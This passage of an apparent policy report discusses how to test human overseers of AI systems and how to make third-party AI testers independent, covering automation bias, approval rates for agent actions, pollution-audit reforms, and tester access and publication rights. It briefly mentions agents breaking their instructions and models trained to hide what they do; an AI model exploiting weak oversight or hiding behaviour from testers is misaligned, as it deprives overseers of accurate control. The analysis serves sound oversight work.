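| Discrimination (d′) | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 1.04 |
| Faulty cases missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |

For A, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. For B, it is 0.25 − (−2.33), or 2.58. A and B are about equally good at telling faulty cases from sound ones, but B misses four times as many failures as A and raises a tenth as many false alarms.

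Which overseer is preferable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A catches 30 more failures than B but raises 891 more false alarms, about 30 for each extra catch. If clearing a false alarm takes five minutes, each extra catch takes about two and a half hours of work. That may be too much work to save a £250 refund, but it would be worth doing if the failure were a missed cancer.

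The remedy also depends on which of the two numbers is the problem. An overseer with low discrimination may need better training or better information. B has good discrimination and mainly needs a reason to flag more readily, such as a clear instruction or a manager who doesn't complain about false alarms. A report should also give the raw counts, because the calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of case.

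The number of planted faults limits what the tester can conclude. An overseer who catches 45 out of 50 has a measured sensitivity of 90%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%, which doesn't quite support the shop's claim of at least 80%. Catching 180 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85% to 93%. As with repeated scenarios in a test of the AI, fifty versions of the same forged receipt would provide less information than fifty different faults.

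Planting 50 faults takes time if they are to remain rare. At one per 200 cases, it takes 10,000 cases, or 100 working days for an overseer who handles 100 a day. The shop could get an answer sooner by pooling results from several overseers, but it would then be certifying the team's average performance rather than any one person's.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Testing the overseer in one afternoon with a stack of cases, half of them faulty, would be much quicker, but it would probably overstate how well they catch faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

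Wolfe and colleagues (2007) followed this up in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. They found that making targets rare changed people's threshold but left their discrimination about the same, so it turned people like overseer A into people like overseer B. Several attempts to correct the threshold failed. Short bursts of retraining with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare and the volunteers got no feedback.

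Trained professionals show the same pattern in real work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A tester relying on that session would have certified that the service found 88% of cancers when it was finding 70%. Reading a refund file is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it would be rash to assume there is none.

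Airports have long tested baggage screeners during live work using threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, a message appears on the screen, so the system gives feedback as well as measuring performance. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, recommend aggregating the data before judging an individual, because small samples are unreliable. They also recommend using a large, representative library of threats and accounting for each image's difficulty, since a gun seen from the side in a nearly empty bag is easier to spot than one seen end-on under a laptop.

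### When the AI endorses the error

An AI system usually outputs a judgment, unlike an X-ray machine without automatic detection, which doesn't assess whether a bag is safe. A confident wrong judgment can mislead someone who would otherwise have noticed the problem.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists perform when an AI system's suggestions are wrong. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms along with category ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced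 radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

Training may not be enough to stop people from following incorrect AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. One group received sound advice from a language model on six written cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The training may have reduced the harm from the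 errors, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group, but it did not eliminate it. Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. Julia Cecil and colleagues (2024) found in a personnel selection task that explaining the AI's reasoning did not reduce the harm done by incorrect advice.

A test of an overseer should present each planted fault with the AI's usual confident recommendation. It should also include cases in which the AI is right but looks wrong, because otherwise an overseer could score well by distrusting everything.

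Many people oversee programming agents every day by approving their actions. By default, Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for approval before it runs many commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure while introducing a feature that replaces many of the requests with automatic checks, so it had a reason to present the requests as ineffective.

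The 93% approval rate does not show how well users oversee the agent. Suppose one of 100 requests is harmful. One user might refuse it along with six sound requests, which is excellent oversight with a few false alarms. Another might approve it and refuse seven sound requests. Both approve 93% of requests, and testers could tell them apart only by planting harmful requests.

Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. To find out, a tester would have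 to plant faults in the agent's work as well as in the permission requests.

Adding a second person helps less if both see the same advice. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. But a convincing false match may mislead both, just as two testers can share a blind spot. People may also take less care when they know a colleague is checking too. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring example with two overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. The tester should measure how often both overseers miss the same planted fault.

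### Whether training can make up for too little time or authority

A sceptic might object that this testing focuses on the wrong thing, because an overseer who has ten seconds per case, or who isn't allowed to stop the system, will fail however good the training is.

The objection is largely right about authority. Suppose an overseer detects 90% of failures but can stop the action in only half of those cases, because the manager who must agree is often away. Then oversight prevents 45% of failures. Perfect detection would raise that only to 50%, while a stop button that always works would raise it to 90%. So the tester should record whether the payment stopped as well as whether the overseer objected. Authority also has to be usable. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and an overseer who expects trouble after every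 false alarm may hesitate to use the authority they formally have.

With time, training can make some difference. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or using what they knew about the AI's weaknesses.

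Suppose an overseer has time to check only 20 of the 82 answers properly. If the overseer picks them at random, they will on average see about a quarter of the errors. A trained overseer who knows where the AI tends to go wrong might pick 20 answers that contain half of the errors. The other half would still get through, and better grading skills would not catch them, because nobody reads those answers.

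The tester can measure how workload and training affect oversight in a particular workplace by planting the same kinds of fault at different workloads, with trained and untrained overseers. If trained people with 15 seconds per case miss more faults than untrained people with a minute, the deployer should reduce the workload before it buys more training. The certificate should state the overseer's powers and the workload, since a result at 100 cases a day doesn't support a claim about 400.

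### Loss of skill and retesting

Overseers may also get worse over time, because people who rely on an AI system get less practice at doing the work themselves. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, since using AI can undermine the expertise needed to oversee it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors there still did some examinations without the AI, and the researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

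The study was observational, so differences between the patients or other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. It also involved only 19 doctors, all experienced. But a drop of six percentage points within months is large enough that an overseer's certificate shouldn't last for years without a check.

The retest should include some cases with the AI's recommendation hidden. Otherwise an overseer who can no longer judge cases alone could keep scoring well as long as the AI is usually right, and the loss of skill would appear only when the AI failed. Practice without the AI might also help preserve the skill, although the colonoscopy study didn't test that.

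Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat an empirical test, but mention updates to the AI and changes of staff as possible occasions. Even an update that improves the system can justify a retest. If the agent fails less often, the overseer's threshold for flagging a failure may rise, and the remaining errors may be of a kind the overseer has never seen. A new screen or a heavier workload would also justify a retest. A deployer that plants a few faults every week will build up a continuous record and may notice a decline in the overseer's performance between formal tests.

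### Who examines the overseer

Under Article 26, the deployer chooses the overseers and is responsible for their competence. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 requires an outsider to examine the overseers. If the deployer hires, trains and tests them, the result is a first-party check, even if the deployer calls it a certificate.

The deployer has reasons to make that test easy, since false alarms take up its staff's time and misses often harm other people. If a hiring system wrongly rejects a good applicant and the overseer doesn't notice, the applicant loses a job and the employer may never find out. An employer might therefore be content with overseer B, or with someone who flags even less. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any oversight arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Writing down the pass mark before the test makes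 that harder.

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. This outside examination tested the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, whereas planted X-ray images measure only whether a screener recognises a threat on the screen. The investigators worked for the same department as the screening agency, but not for the agency itself, and that was enough independence to produce an embarrassing result.

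A fully external examination isn't always practical, because the people who know the work best are often inside the organisation. American airlines use their own pilots for many of the regular checks on colleagues, but the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve those examiners. A deployer of AI could share the work similarly. Its staff would supply realistic cases and keep planted errors from doing harm, and the developer would list the system's known failures. An outside tester would choose which errors to plant, keep the answer key and score the test.

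The overseers also have an interest in the scores. If they can lose their jobs over one bad month, they will warn one another when they recognise a planted case, and the scores will rise without any improvement in oversight. The deployer can reduce this temptation by using early results for training and by not judging individuals on a handful of cases. It should also change the planted faults regularly and keep them secret from managers whose bonuses depend on the team's score.

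## Choosing, paying and accrediting the tester

A company that hires an outside tester usually picks the tester, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same one again. This might make the tester lenient, but the size of the effect is hard to establish because hardly anyone repeats the tester's work to check for mistakes. A team of economists did repeat audits of factory pollution in western India, and their experiment is the best evidence available on how to choose and pay a tester.

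### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 factories.

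The researchers picked about half of the factories at random and changed how they were audited. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "back-checks". The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

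The other factories kept the old system and reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, with 73% of the readings just below the limit. The back-checks found that 59% of the factories were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

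Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the trial. But some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

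Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut back. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those extreme readings were genuine, since the factories had a history of violations.

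Factories had good reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the trial. An AI developer that faces no consequences for a bad report has much less reason to improve its product.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons offer some evidence, though neither was randomised. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. Auditors who had recently been through a back-check became more accurate at factories under the old system too, perhaps because they now expected checks there. Duflo and colleagues call the evidence on back-checks tentative.

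The parts probably depend on one another. If a factory can choose its auditor, an auditor paid a fixed fee still wants to be chosen again. If nobody repeats the readings, an assigned auditor can take a bribe or skip the work. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements, even an auditor with no wish to please the factory will be tempted to make some up.

Back-checks may not be enough by themselves. Suppose a tester can keep a client worth £1 million in future profit by passing a bad system, and a back-check would expose this one time in five. The tester would have to lose more than roughly £5 million when caught for honesty to be more profitable, and a small testing firm may not have that much to lose. If someone other than the client assigns the testers, the client can no longer reward leniency with repeat business. This removes most of the £1 million gain, so a much smaller penalty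 is enough.

The package is harder to use for AI testing than for pollution testing. Gujarat's back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same procedures. A second AI tester can rerun a sample of tests on the same frozen version of a model, but nobody can remeasure a judgement such as "this model is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe". Paying testers to agree with a back-check also encourages them to use the back-checker's methods. That is harmless when a standard method exists, but in AI it could lead every tester to miss the same problems. It would be safer to reward testers for finding deliberately planted faults, because the right answer is known in advance. Random assignment also requires enough competent firms. Gujarat had 42 in the first year of the trial, doing fairly routine work.

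### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned large numbers of mortgages into securities, chose an agency to rate them and paid its fee. If one agency was too strict, the bank could go to another. Investors relied heavily on the ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

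Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the payment arrangement mattered. The first found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

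These studies are observational, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Payment also can't explain the whole failure, because the agencies relied on models that underestimated the chance of house prices falling nationwide. A rater on a government salary using the same models would have made many of the same mistakes.

In 2008 New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed that issuers would have to pay for ratings upfront. An agency then had less reason to give a flattering rating just to collect its fee, but the issuer could still choose a different agency next time. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

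### Who could pay an AI tester

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. It can start at once, needs no new institution, and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk and profits from the product. But Gujarat's old audits and the pre-crisis credit ratings worked the same way. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the crudest form of pressure, though the developer can still decline to rehire a strict tester.

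With a pooled levy, every developer pays into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and a separate body uses the money to hire and assign testers. This comes closest to the Gujarat reform, although the researchers raised the money for that pool themselves, so the trial didn't test an industry levy. Very few companies build frontier models. If four contributed equally, each would supply a quarter of the budget and could make a serious threat to withdraw, so the levy would have to be compulsory. It would also do little good if each developer could still pick its own tester and have the fund pay.

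A government can pay testers from taxes, give them legal powers, and let them use classified information about weapons. Their income then depends on politicians instead of developers, but politicians may want their own country's AI companies to succeed or may lose interest after an election. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

Philanthropic funding lets testers start work before any law or levy exists and refuse all company money. But donors have their own opinions and investments, and a tester has to keep them happy too. Donations also don't automatically grow with the number of models that need testing.

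Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy. An insurer that covers the damage an AI system causes loses money if a tester passes a bad system. American fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s, for much the same reason. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents, is trying to combine standards and insurance in a similar way. But an insurer has no direct stake in losses above the policy limit. If a policy covers £10 million and a failure causes £500 million of damage, the insurer bears only 2% of the loss.

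The best choice therefore depends on what is being tested. For the shop's refund agent, payment by the developer or an insurer may be good enough, since wrongful refunds cost the shop money and it will probably notice them in its accounts. Most of the people a frontier model could harm are not its customers and had no say in choosing the tester. That makes the case for a compulsory levy or government funding, with someone else assigning the testers, much stronger.

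### Who pays now

METR relies on donations and refuses payment from AI companies, including for work such as its review of the Hugging Face break-in. Critics still question its independence. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks, for example, points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

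A tester that takes no money from developers still needs their cooperation. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Although METR doesn't depend on AI companies for income, they can stop inviting it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems, an arrangement METR presumably wants to keep.

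Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a large consultancy, to provide embedded evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) raises the obvious objection in the headline of an article, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

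The fee may matter less than the other business between the two companies. Anthropic (2025) announced in December the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it. Accenture therefore makes money by helping businesses adopt a product whose safety it is also paid to assess. If its evaluators published something alarming about Claude, its consultants might lose work.

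Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing large debts. The US Congress then restricted which other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

Some facts favor Accenture's independence. It is big enough to survive losing one client, and its other customers would be angry to learn that it had hidden a serious fault. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* also reports that Anthropic will use other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A reader of Accenture's findings would still want to know whether Faculty's managers lose anything when sales of Claude-related services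 fall.

### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want embedded evaluators not to be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, to have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and to accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators' funding to continue after an unflattering report.

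Accenture would probably fail the condition on commercial business if it evaluated Anthropic. The letter would allow an ordinary fee from the developer as long as it didn't depend on the result. So it would rule out an evaluator with a large consulting practice built around the developer's product but allow a small firm that gets most of its income from one developer, even though the small firm may have more to lose by offending its client. The signatories' demand for secure funding would address this, but they don't specify where the money should come from.

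The signatories include the heads of Transluce and of FAR.AI, another nonprofit that tests AI models, as well as a METR employee. Their organisations could gain work if the rules excluded consultancies, though all of them signed in a personal capacity. Their condition on commercial ties is still reasonable, since financial auditors already work under a similar one.

The letter cites AEF-1, a set of standard terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how such conditions could become routine. It lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as early users. Common terms help because a single tester has little bargaining power. If one tester asks for the right to publish, the developer can hire another that doesn't, but this is harder when all the good testers ask for it. The signatories want such conditions codified and enforced, and write that far more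 work is needed.

### Shares and other personal ties

The letter's minimum conditions on ownership and commercial business apply to organisations, but individual testers can have conflicts too. Some experts on frontier models still own shares in a developer they used to work for. Suppose an expert holds $2 million of shares in a developer and receives $20,000 for reviewing its new model. If a damning review would lower the share price by 2%, the expert would lose $40,000, twice the fee. An expert with shares in a rival might profit from being too harsh.

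Shares are easier to deal with than friendships. An employer can require its testers to list their holdings and either sell any shares in a developer or stay out of evaluations of that developer. Some shares in private companies can't easily be sold, so testers who hold them have to stay out.

The small size of the field is a good argument against banning everyone with ties to any developer, but a much weaker one against banning only people with ties to the company under test. If there were 40 qualified people, with ten tied to company A, ten to company B, ten to company C and ten to none, the broader ban would leave ten people and the narrower one would leave 30. People who are excluded can still help. A former employee of company A could tell the testers where to look for problems, provided that somebody else decides what the evidence shows.

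Disclosure of a conflict of interest is a weak remedy on its own. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who disclosed this conflict gave even more inflated advice, and the volunteers didn't discount it enough to compensate. A statement of interests at the end of a report is useful to a sceptical reader, but it doesn't make the report more accurate.

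Other psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial, even when they try. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But measuring pollution takes less judgement than assessing an AI model, so unconscious bias may be a bigger problem in AI testing.

### Who checks the tester

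Accreditation is a formal finding by another body that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of work. The accreditor normally charges the testers it accredits, which creates the same conflict of interest one level up. The EU limits this problem by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, so that testers can't choose a lenient one in their own country.

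Gujarat's auditors were already certified. Every four-person team needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still falsified more than a quarter of the readings, because hardly anyone checked their work. An accreditor of AI testers that examines only qualifications and written procedures could miss just as much, so it should also repeat a sample of the tests.

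The main rules for AI testers differ in how much force they have:

| Measure | Status | Independence rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; state criteria for testers due May 2027 | Fee can't depend on the result; developer can't control conclusions | Tester's designation suspended or ended |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | No audit if a tie would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
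| EU AI Act, third-party assessment | In law; duties for high-risk systems start from December 2027 | Assessor can't help develop the system or do conflicting consultancy | Loss of designation; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Evaluators must be independent and external | None for the evaluator |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Does not define who may assess | None |

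California has gone furthest in regulating testers. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official status for expert AI auditors, called independent verification organisations. When the state decides who qualifies, it must consider whether the auditor manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control. Auditors may accept payment from the company they assess "at reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result. Each year, they must also report any changes in their funding that affect their independence. The law gave officials until January 2028 to publish the criteria, but a September executive order moved the deadline to May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

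Audits are voluntary under SB 813, but a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider that the developer had one done to a recognised standard. The court doesn't have to treat the audit as conclusive. The possible benefit in court may encourage audits, but a developer that mainly wants that protection has little reason to choose the strictest auditor.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and auditors may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. SB 813 defines the same kind of audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If that definition also applies under AB 1405, a test of what a model can do, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6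 Sol, might not require registration.

Legislators weakened the employment rule before AB 1405 passed. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version only bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can therefore apply to the developer the day after finishing, and may be tempted to please the developer during the audit. The general ban on ties that impair independence may cover some of these cases, but a fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce.

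Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Neither law changes this. Both are closer to the 2008 agreement on credit ratings than to the Gujarat reform, because the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again.

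California's expert group went further in the recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026. Its four members include Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Length News, 2026) reports that the group wants independent testing to be compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use. CalMatters adds that the group recommends licensing auditors and letting the state revoke the licence of any auditor that lacks independence or technical expertise. The group also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, which is the part of the Gujarat reform that SB 813 leaves out.

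The group also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Unlike a pooled levy, it would fund CalCompute, a public computing project, rather than audits. If audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would give developers a reason to buy fewer of them. All of these proposals need legislation, and California's legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December.

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer carries out the assessment itself. Under the ISO/IEC standard's definitions, this is a first-party check. The Act requires an outside assessor, known as a notified body, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Where the Act's own third-party procedure applies, the developer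 can usually choose any notified body, so it could look for a lenient one.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent external evaluators for their most capable models, with two main exceptions. They don't need one if the model is similar to another that has already been shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable because the field of evaluators is so small, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

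### What compulsory audits produced in New York

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring outside audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose between job candidates must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary.

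The independence rule bars anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor may still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

The law has produced few public audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can say that a manager always makes the final choice and conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't easily check that claim.

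Enforcement was weak too. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 report, New York State's comptroller found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The penalties are small for a large employer, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although they can accumulate daily. If an audit shows a large difference between groups, Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool, though other discrimination laws may.

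Stricter rules on auditors' independence would have fixed none of this, because most of the employers in the search had published no audit. California's expert group has proposed compulsory testing of AI models. A law based on that proposal would need to define which models it covers in terms that an outsider can check, such as the computing power used in training.

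## Setting the tester's access and right to publish

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to keep refusing money from AI companies. But it still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply METR with access and tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. A developer that pays a tester nothing can still influence the result by deciding what the tester sees and may publish.

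Suppose a developer has recorded 20 incidents in which its agents broke their instructions, and gives the tester files on only five, all minor. Even if the tester reads those files carefully and describes them honestly, readers will get the wrong idea of the other 15. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar mistake with models. A developer usually has several models at once, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A tester who sees only the flagship may correctly report that it is well controlled and never learn about a riskier one.

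Control over publication does a different kind of damage, because it can make a clean report useless as evidence. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and the tester finds such faults 80% of the time without raising false alarms. If the tester can publish freely, a clean report should lower the readers' estimate to about 5%. If the developer cuts every unwelcome finding and nobody may mention the cuts, every report looks clean, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

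### The terms to negotiate

The agreement should name the models the tester will examine, including unreleased ones. It should also cover checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, because they can show when an unwanted behavior first appeared. The tester needs a version without safeguards to find out what would happen if the safeguards failed, and a way to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

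Testers describe their level of access by colour. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes with them. Grey-box access is anything in between.

Testers need access to more than the model to answer some questions. To check directly whether training rewarded the model for hiding what it does, they need the training data and records. A written policy describes what staff should do before a release, but testers need meeting notes, incident reports and internal messages to find out what staff did.

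Interviewing employees helps because they know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Interviews are less useful if the company picks the employees or a manager sits in.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to be able to widen the scope of an audit while it is under way. For example, a tester checking the shop's refund agent might notice that it also reveals customers' addresses. If the contract covered only wrongful refunds, the tester would have to leave this more serious fault out of the report.

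An agreement should set a minimum period for the tester's access and say how the tester can extend it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones, and they had over a thousand long records to read. The agreement should also limit the developer's power to reject individual testers. A developer can reasonably refuse someone who fails a security check, but if it doesn't have to give a reason, it could keep out the strictest people.

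Developers have good reasons to protect some information. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and attackers also target testers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as having testers work on the developer's premises and computers, or showing the most secret material to only part of the team. These precautions protect secrets without giving the developer control over the conclusions.

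The agreement should list in advance the kinds of information the developer may remove from the published report, and let the tester say whether the removals matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A tester can also examine material that the public never sees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers therefore know that someone outside the company has checked the passages they can't see.

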